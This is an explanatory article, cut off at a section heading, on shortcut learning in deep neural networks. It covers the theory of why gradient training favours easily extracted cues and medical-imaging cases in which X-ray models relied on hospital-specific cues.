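# Shortcut learning in deep networks and why explaining such models misleads scientists

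## Shortcuts, explanations and prior knowledge

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems, especially deep neural networks, to solve a task using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the collected data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that appears to recognise cows well until it is tested on pictures of cows away from grassland, because it had been using the grass. For engineers, this makes the network unreliable. Scientists have a further problem, because they increasingly train networks on measurements of nature and then examine what the networks use, in the hope of learning which properties of the world matter. A scientist who had never seen a cow and examined this network would form a false belief about cows.

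### Training and testing

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a class or a probability. Training starts with random parameters and a set of examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and an optimisation procedure changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss. These steps repeat many times. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs using different features of the input get the same loss.

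A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since it may have fitted peculiarities of the training examples (overfitting). Practitioners therefore split their data at random before training and test the finished network on a part they held back. This detects overfitting well but does nothing to detect shortcuts, because both parts come from the same collection and contain the same accidental cues.

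### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. They illustrate it with a toy dataset of images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A network with three fully connected layers easily learned to classify these images, as well as new ones with the same arrangement. But it had learned to use position and ignore shape, so its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the test images so that position no longer correlated with class.

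At least three rules fit the training images. They can be sorted by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would use shape, but nothing in the images marks it as the right choice. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient in which three of the same researchers retell the experiment, argues that there is therefore no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. When several rules fit equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some solutions over others, and in practice it often favours the rule that is easiest to learn.

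Whether a solution counts as a shortcut therefore depends on somebody's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution is the intended one depends on who is judging. The core feature is the property that the task is meant to be about, such as shape in the toy example or signs of disease in an X-ray. With stars and moons, everybody knows the core feature in advance and can check whether the network uses it. A scientist who trains a network to find out which features matter is in a worse position, because the core feature is what she wants to discover.

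Researchers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" loosely as synonyms, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes before proposing a formal definition that links shortcuts to confounders. A confounder is a factor, separate from what the task is about, that influences both an input feature and the label and so makes the feature predictive. Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, still keeps the core of the 2020 definition, treating shortcuts as rules that hold within the training distribution and fail outside it. The paper also distinguishes two failures, learning the accidental feature and losing the core one.

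### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution test uses held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses data collected elsewhere, or altered on purpose, so that accidental cues no longer predict the right answer. Machine-learning papers often abbreviate the two as i.i.d. and o.o.d. The stars-and-moons network passed the in-distribution test but failed the out-of-distribution test.

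An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the cue that the shortcut relies on. Suppose the researchers had randomised the size of the stars and moons but left them in their usual corners. The test would have caught a network that counted white pixels, but not one that used position. So a good score on altered data shows that a model doesn't depend on the cues that the alteration removed, but it may still rely on others. Geirhos and colleagues add that such a test needs a well-defined intended solution. If a network is trained on photographs and tested on white noise, the distribution changes, but there is no right answer for the network to give.

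Scientists have long expected their theories to succeed on more than similar data. In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) distinguish generalisation, success on data equivalent to the training data, from extrapolation, success on data of a different kind. They give the example of planetary models built from epicycles, circles that move along other circles. These models made excellent predictions for their time, but astronomers had to add more circles to fit new observations. Newton's mechanics, by contrast, held far beyond the observations that led to it.

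### Two animal precedents

Psychologists met the same difficulty in animals long before anyone trained a deep network. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out its answers with a hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when the horse was shown a card with a number on it, it tapped correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, the horse answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which it could see the questioner and in only two of the 35 in which it could not. It wore the blinders in both cases, so their discomfort did not explain the errors. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

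An earlier, flawed version of the blinder test had suggested the opposite. The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as ones in which the horse could not see. By that count, the horse got about half of its "blind" answers right, and several observers concluded that it needed no visual sign. An out-of-distribution test that only partly removes a cue can similarly suggest that a model does not need the cue.

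The evidence for the other precedent is much thinner. Rats in a maze seemed to tell subtly different colours apart, which was odd because rats have crude colour vision at best. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues heard the story in a personal communication in the early 1990s, and their informant confirmed it by email in 2019. The Gradient places it in a laboratory at the University of Oxford. The anecdote is still relevant because, without that control, the researchers would have drawn a false conclusion about rat vision.

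### AUC

Many studies, especially medical ones, report a model's performance as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that if every person with the disease is paired with every person without it, the AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the person with the disease. For example, if three sick patients get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The model orders all of them correctly except one, in which the sick patient at 0.4 ranks below the healthy one at 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

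Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 on 894 women recruited several years after those in the development data. Medical statisticians use the term "external validation" for testing on people from another time, place or setting, which is close to an out-of-distribution test. Internal validation uses people from the same population as the development data and corresponds to an in-distribution test.

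The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would not change it, even if no patient then appeared to be at risk. The AUC also does not show what the order is based on. A rule that used only position would have an AUC of 1 on stars and moons in their usual corners, and 0.5 once the positions were random.

### Explaining a model and explaining nature

Scientists need to explain their models because a more accurate model can be harder to interpret. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who uses records from Portuguese schools to study how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She first fits a straight line. Its slope is 0.77, which means that one more point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics, and she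 can read this directly off the model. She then trains a three-layer network on all the pupils' recorded attributes. The mean squared error on held-out pupils drops from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour computed after training. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. For images, researchers often display these scores as a heat map over the image. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not that computation reflects how the world works.

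People use such explanations for two purposes, which Freiesleben and colleagues argue should be kept separate. In a model audit, someone examines the model to learn about the model itself. The auditor is sceptical and can check the model against, for example, known answers or legal requirements. In scientific inference, someone examines the model to learn about the phenomenon. The scientist has to trust the model, because she wants to learn from it what she does not yet know. If a heat map highlights the grass around a cow, an auditor can see that the model is at fault, but a scientist who does not know what cows are would think she had discovered something about them.

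Researchers disagree about how far the second use can go. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues write that an explanation of this kind is "fundamentally about the model" and does not describe the world that produced the data. Oh and Jin (2026) go further in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, arguing that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation cannot, on its own, justify a claim about how a phenomenon works. At most, it can suggest hypotheses that need other support. Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful and hold that suitable methods can recover real properties of the phenomenon from a model, with estimates of the uncertainty.

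The two views are less opposed than they look, because Freiesleben and his co-authors mean associations between features and outcomes, while Oh and Jin are denying claims about causes and mechanisms. But the hopeful view offers little protection against shortcuts. In the stars-and-moons images, position was associated with class, so a flawless inference about associations in those data would have included it.

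### Where prior knowledge can enter

If the data do not single out the right rule, the obvious candidate for doing so is prior knowledge, meaning what scientists know about a subject before training starts. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, follow an earlier review by Karniadakis and colleagues in naming three places to add it.

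- **Data.** One can add training images with the stars and moons in every position, and position then stops predicting the class.
- **Loss.** One can add a penalty for outputs that break a known law, such as the conservation of energy, so that training drifts away from them.
- **Architecture.** One can build the network so that it cannot express the unwanted rule; a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, would rule out the position shortcut by design, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

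The difference in strength matters. Changes to the data or the loss make some rules more likely and leave every rule available, whereas a change to the architecture can take rules away altogether. (Braun and colleagues reserve the term "inductive bias" for this last case. The broader sense given above, which covers data, loss and optimisation too, is the more common one in work on shortcuts.)

In all three places, somebody has to know beforehand that position is irrelevant, or that energy is conserved. That is easy with stars and moons but can be very hard in a young science. Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies that built physical knowledge into models for monitoring the condition of machines and batteries, and found that these models consistently predicted better than conventional baselines. Advocates also hope that the approach will help models generalise, infer causes and become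 easier to interpret, but the reviewers found too little evidence for some of these benefits.

### The chain of claims

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, join most of these pieces into a single argument. Predictive models, they write, often rely on spurious correlations and break down when conditions change; research on interpretability is about "interpreting the model, not the world"; and so explanatory structure has to come in during training, because nobody can count on extracting it afterwards. This is a position paper, and its steps need separate evidence. Oh and Jin's objection, for one, would apply to a network with no shortcut in it at all. Spelled out, the chain runs as follows:

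1. Where the data offer a shortcut, training often selects it over the core feature.
2. An in-distribution test does not reveal the shortcut, and performance drops on data from elsewhere.
3. Post-hoc explanations do not reliably reveal it either.
4. Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model can be false of the world, because a network can arrive at the right predictions by a route that nature does not take.
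5. Prior knowledge, put into the data, the loss or the architecture, can steer training towards the right rule, though at some cost and with the danger that the scientists' own assumptions then produce the finding.

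## Why training settles on shortcuts

Two rules that fit the training data equally well have the same loss, so inductive bias determines which one the network learns. For the same reason, models with equal test accuracy can make different predictions on other data. Inductive bias comes largely from the architecture, which makes some functions easier to express than others, and the optimiser, which starts from particular weights and changes them in a particular way.

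The optimiser also influences which solution training reaches. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate without error. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Infinitely many boundaries separate the data, but gradient descent approaches the one with the maximum margin, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It does this even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches a different boundary, and the popular optimiser Adam changes the outcome too.

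*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a similar dependence in small linear networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the data one after another, from strongest to weakest, while an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them all at the same speed.

### One step of training

A small example shows how gradient descent can favour a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Each training example has a label of +1 or −1 and two input features. The core feature is always 0.1 times the label. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the examples. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Any positive weight on the core feature, with zero weight on the shortcut, would classify every example correctly.

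Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label multiplied by the model's output. Both weights start at zero, so m is zero for every example, and at that point the loss falls half as fast as m rises. The size of the gradient for each weight is therefore half the average of label times feature. For the core feature, this product is always 0.1, so the gradient's size is 0.05. For the shortcut, this product is +1 in 95% of the examples and −1 in the other 5%, so the average is 0.9 and the gradient's size is 0.45.

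With a step size of 1, the first step sets the core feature's weight to 0.05 and the shortcut's to 0.45. The core feature then contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the output, and the shortcut contributes 0.45, which is 90 times as much. The core feature's small size reduces both the gradient for its weight and the amount that weight adds to the output.

The model now follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. Its accuracy is 95% on data like the training data, 50% on data where the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, and 5% where the shortcut agrees 5% of the time. Without the shortcut in the training data, the same first step would have produced a model that is always right.

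Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a more general version of this comparison for very wide networks. Early training favours the shortcut if its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If strength means size, the condition in the example above is 1 × 0.9 > 0.1. They also trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they recorded the network's output for the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

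### Training to the limit

The table follows the two-feature model further, still with a step size of 1.

| Steps | Core feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Accuracy when the shortcut agrees in 95%, 50% and 5% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 95%, 50%, 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 95%, 50%, 5% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 100%, 100%, 100% |

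Within about a hundred steps, the shortcut's contribution climbs to nearly 2.9. By then the model classifies 95% of the examples correctly and confidently, so each of those examples adds little to the gradient. The gradient on the core weight drops from 0.05 to about 0.009, and half of what remains comes from the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. The core feature's contribution catches up with the shortcut's after roughly 2,400 steps. From then on the model classifies every example correctly, whether or not the shortcut is right.

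If training continued forever, the model would approach the maximum-margin solution, which gives the shortcut no weight because any weight would bring the 5% of exceptions closer to the decision boundary. But it approaches this solution extremely slowly. The shortcut's weight settles near 1.5 instead of returning to zero, and its share of the output shrinks only because the core feature's weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps, the shortcut still contributes 18% as much as the core feature.

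Without these exceptions, the shortcut would have agreed with the label in every training example, and it would have contributed 100 times as much as the core feature even in the maximum-margin solution.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a nearly identical example and proved that the shortcut's share shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time. It shrinks more slowly the more often the shortcut agrees with the label. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they used a set of images with an added cue that agreed with the label exactly half the time, which made it useless for prediction. They then copied the images in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies did not change the maximum-margin boundary, but networks trained on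 the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

Practitioners often stop training when the score on held-out data stops improving. In the two-feature example, held-out accuracy is 95% after the first step and stays there for about 2,400 steps. Someone who stopped then would have a model that uses the shortcut, and might attribute the remaining 5% error to noise. The loss would be a better guide because it keeps falling during this period.

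### When longer training does not help

Training for longer does not reliably stop a model from relying on shortcuts. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a core feature that perfectly predicted the label, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The shortcut was ten times the size of the core feature, the same ratio as above. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss had fallen to around one billionth, but the model still did worse than guessing on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

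The many noise inputs let the model memorise the exceptions by their particular noise values and keep using the shortcut for everything else. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough shortcut, enough noise inputs and few enough exceptions, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples.

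Nagarajan and colleagues found a related effect with handwritten digits. A classifier needs larger weights to separate many digits with a wide margin than to separate a few. Using the shortcut for the majority and fitting the few exceptions separately therefore takes smaller weights than separating all the digits without the shortcut. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest weights, so it relies on the shortcut.

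Both results suggest that inductive bias is the cause, since the core feature in these data is sufficient by itself. Puli and colleagues support this by changing the loss. In their linear task, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must use only the core feature, and losses that encourage equal margins reduced shortcut learning on several image and text tasks.

### Predictivity and availability

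*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the worked example, the shortcut is less predictive than the core feature (95% against 100%) but more available, because it is ten times as large.

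Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data so that they could vary a feature's predictiveness and availability independently. Each example started as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature, drawn from bell curves whose centres depended on the label. A feature was more predictive when its centres for the two labels were further apart. They then multiplied each number by an availability factor, spread it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input space, and added the results. In some experiments, they made a feature harder to recover by first passing it through layers of a random network.

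The core feature was right only 90% of the time, so some use of the shortcut was sensible. The researchers tested each trained model on a 30 by 30 grid of combinations of the two features and scored how closely its answers followed each feature. They then subtracted the same score for the statistically optimal classifier to get the shortcut bias, which is zero for a model that uses the shortcut exactly as much as the data justify.

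When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the gap in availability was large enough, they relied on this shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and ResNet18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less informative.

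Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) was enough to create it. The linear model in the worked example did rely on a shortcut, but it was trained with a different loss. Hermann and colleagues used squared error, which has a finite optimum. Making a feature ten times larger makes its best weight ten times smaller and leaves the predictions unchanged, so availability affects how quickly a linear model reaches its solution but not the solution itself. The worked example uses the logistic loss, which has no finite optimum here, and the model relies on the shortcut during its long approach to the limit.

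One theory explains the hidden layer's effect by approximating a very wide network with a kernel method, which builds predictions from a fixed set of component functions. Only one component matters in a linear network, so stretching a feature can change the size of the output but not its pattern. A ReLU network has two components, and stretching a feature changes their mixture. The resulting formula multiplies each feature's availability by a measure of its predictivity, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product. For example, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available.

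The proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. It replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes tightly clustered data, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The experiments are better evidence that the bias is large enough to matter.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

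Older work described the same tendency under other names. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions, which researchers at first welcomed as a reason why large networks do not overfit more. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) drew attention to its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one dataset, a feature that needed a single straight boundary could reach 95% accuracy, while many others, which needed six pieces each, could reach 100%. Networks trained on all of them scored about 95% and ignored the perfect features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%, which shows that they could learn the complex ones.

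Shah and colleagues also made images by placing a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Several standard networks classified these images by the digit alone, and swapping the photographs at random did not change the results. Yet one of the same architectures distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

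*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this test and reaches a milder conclusion. When its analysis keeps only a network's top-ranked components, which it treats as the most important features, the networks generally do use the photographs. A network may therefore hold information that its ordinary predictions do not use. It is also unclear how far such tests generalise. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the early demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature.

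*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains the mechanism more fully. Once a network classifies an example correctly using a quickly learned feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, and the remaining features get too little signal to develop. The fall from 0.05 to 0.009 in the worked example is a case of this. The 2020 paper formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second.

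The paper illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate them, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, Adam, dropout and several other standard remedies did not restore the curved boundary.

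Researchers still disagree about what "simple" should mean. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting the length of the rule itself. A complex feature is then worth using only when there are enough data that it shortens the rest of the description by more than it lengthens the rule. More data can thus move a network away from a simple shortcut, but can also make it rely on a complex, unreliable cue that it would not have used with a smaller dataset.

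*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study training as it happens, questions whether networks prefer simple patterns because they are simple. Networks may instead favour patterns that occur unusually often, and nature, or the way people collect data, may make simple patterns common.

### The XOR model

Most proofs in this area cover linear models, or networks so wide that they behave like linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead analyzes a two-layer nonlinear network while both layers train at once. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

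Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so a linear model cannot learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training uses fresh examples at every step.

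By the theorem, if λ is small enough, the network ends up using the shortcut almost exclusively. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens within a number of training steps that would have been enough to learn XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

Training goes through three phases. In the very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as its weight in the output layer. In some units the two weights start with opposite signs, and training pushes the shortcut weight through zero.

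Once the signs match, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow by a similar percentage at each step of this second phase, but they soon fall far behind. At this stage, they lag only because their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the phase, the network's answer on a typical input is the third number.

Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of training, and it has two causes. First, the network is now confident on nearly all examples, so those examples contribute little to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. Second, computing XOR requires hidden units that switch on and off according to the first two numbers, but when a unit's shortcut weight is large, the third number largely determines whether the unit is on. Both effects strengthen as the shortcut weight grows.

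The proof of this last phase requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share of exceptions is fixed, the evidence comes from simulations and an idealised calculation. In the simulations, when λ was large enough, the shortcut weights overshot and then shrank, and several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, and this specialisation may be why retraining only the last layer can recover core features.

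In the idealised calculation for a single hidden unit, the shortcut's contribution settles at log((1 − λ)/λ) before XOR emerges, where λ is the fraction of exceptions. For λ = 5% this is 2.9, which is where the shortcut levelled off in the worked example. The XOR weights then grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. Reducing the exceptions from 5% to 1% therefore makes the core feature emerge about three times more slowly.

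### Real data and pretrained networks

All these proofs start from a core feature and a shortcut that are defined in advance and are usually independent of each other given the label. Real measurements contain many overlapping cues, and no theory yet predicts how available each will be to a given network.

The experiments on natural images only partly support this explanation. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with bird types that were 99% predictive of the label. As they made the backgrounds more predictive, the networks came to rely on them far more than an optimal classifier would. They infer that backgrounds are more available than birds, but this comes close to restating the result. They also tested the idea separately. When they enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or turned the background grey, the networks classified more birds correctly on mismatched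 backgrounds.

The theory also assumes that a network starts from random weights, whereas many networks in use have already been trained on other data. That earlier training makes some features easier to read out than others, so it partly determines which features count as available. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only a new final layer on the birds. Pretraining helped, but the network's accuracy on mismatched birds still depended on how noisy, detailed or large the background was.

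## How shortcuts fail on data from elsewhere

Researchers have to test a network to find out which cues it has learned from real measurements. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where hospitals image the same diseases with different machines and practices. Researchers can try a model on images from another hospital, hide the part of the image that ought to matter, or change only one cue. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

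### Another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early test in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a common image network at the time, on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and kept the Indiana ones for testing.

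A network trained to detect pneumonia in NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai images dropped from 0.802 on new images from there to 0.717 on NIH images. Both also scored a little lower on images from Indiana, but those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to distinguish a small drop from chance.

A network trained on both hospitals together did about as well at each hospital as the networks trained on only one. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. When they scored held-out images from the two hospitals combined, the same network had an AUC of 0.931, though it reached only 0.815 in Indiana.

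The high combined score came largely from mixing two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so roughly 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other images came from Mount Sinai. A rule could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. It would order a sick and a healthy patient correctly if the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which happens in 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs. In another 25% or so, both patients come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

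The networks could easily have learned such a shortcut. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians put on patients to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but removing them would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify it. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so recognizing the department could help a network predict it. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted.

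A more extreme case came in 2020, when many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Several had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also distinguished the sick from the healthy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this arrangement with 408 positive images from scientific publications and assorted websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset that looked fairer, with both positives and negatives from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

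DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. When the networks were tested on the dataset they had not been trained on, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Training on the fairer dataset did not prevent the drop. Its negatives came from a single hospital and its positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

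Such a drop is avoidable. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two COVID-19 models. They trained one on COVIDx, a public collection, and the other on images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The Henry Ford model had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside collections. Choosing between them by their in-distribution scores would have meant picking the model that generalized worse. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) describes another model that performed about as well on outside data, with an AUC of 0.82 internally and 0.79 to 0.82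 elsewhere.

### Other reasons for a drop

A network that uses no shortcuts could still do worse at a new hospital, because hospitals differ in more than accidental cues. The new hospital's patients may have milder disease, which is harder to see. Its labels may also be defined differently. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other sites used. A change in prevalence is less of a concern here, because doubling the number of sick people leaves the AUC unchanged if they are the same kind of patient.

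To address the objection, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. They varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
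| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every row used the same Indiana patients, labels and machines, so they cannot explain why the gap widened when the training hospitals differed. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar data. Indiana had so few cases that each of its figures is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, so the lower scores in that column are weaker evidence than the widening gap.

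DeGrave and colleagues tested the labelling explanation. Published X-rays probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

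Zhang's comparison is useful for the same reason. It tested both models on the same three outside collections, so difficult patients or poor labels there should have lowered the performance of both, but only one model's performance collapsed.

Researchers can also look for a shortcut without data from a new site, by dividing up the test data they already have. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a cancer model on mammograms from St. Louis and from Britain. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams in the test data and 31.4% of the British ones, because the British collection deliberately included extra cancers. The model's AUC was 0.945 on the combined data, but 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. The researchers call this difference the AUC paradox, and it has the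 same cause as the inflated pneumonia score.

They then recombined the exams in two ways. Pairing British cancers with healthy American exams would raise the AUC of a model that treats "British" as a sign of cancer, and pairing American cancers with healthy British exams would lower it. The AUC differed by 0.367 between the two pairings. This difference alone does not prove a shortcut, because British cancers might have been easier to see. But when the team retrained the model with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries, the difference shrank to 0.092. The combined AUC fell to 0.920, while the separate AUCs rose to 0.861 and 0.918.

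A good score at a new hospital is harder to interpret than a bad one, because the model may still be relying on a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will keep part of its score. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

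### Hiding the relevant part

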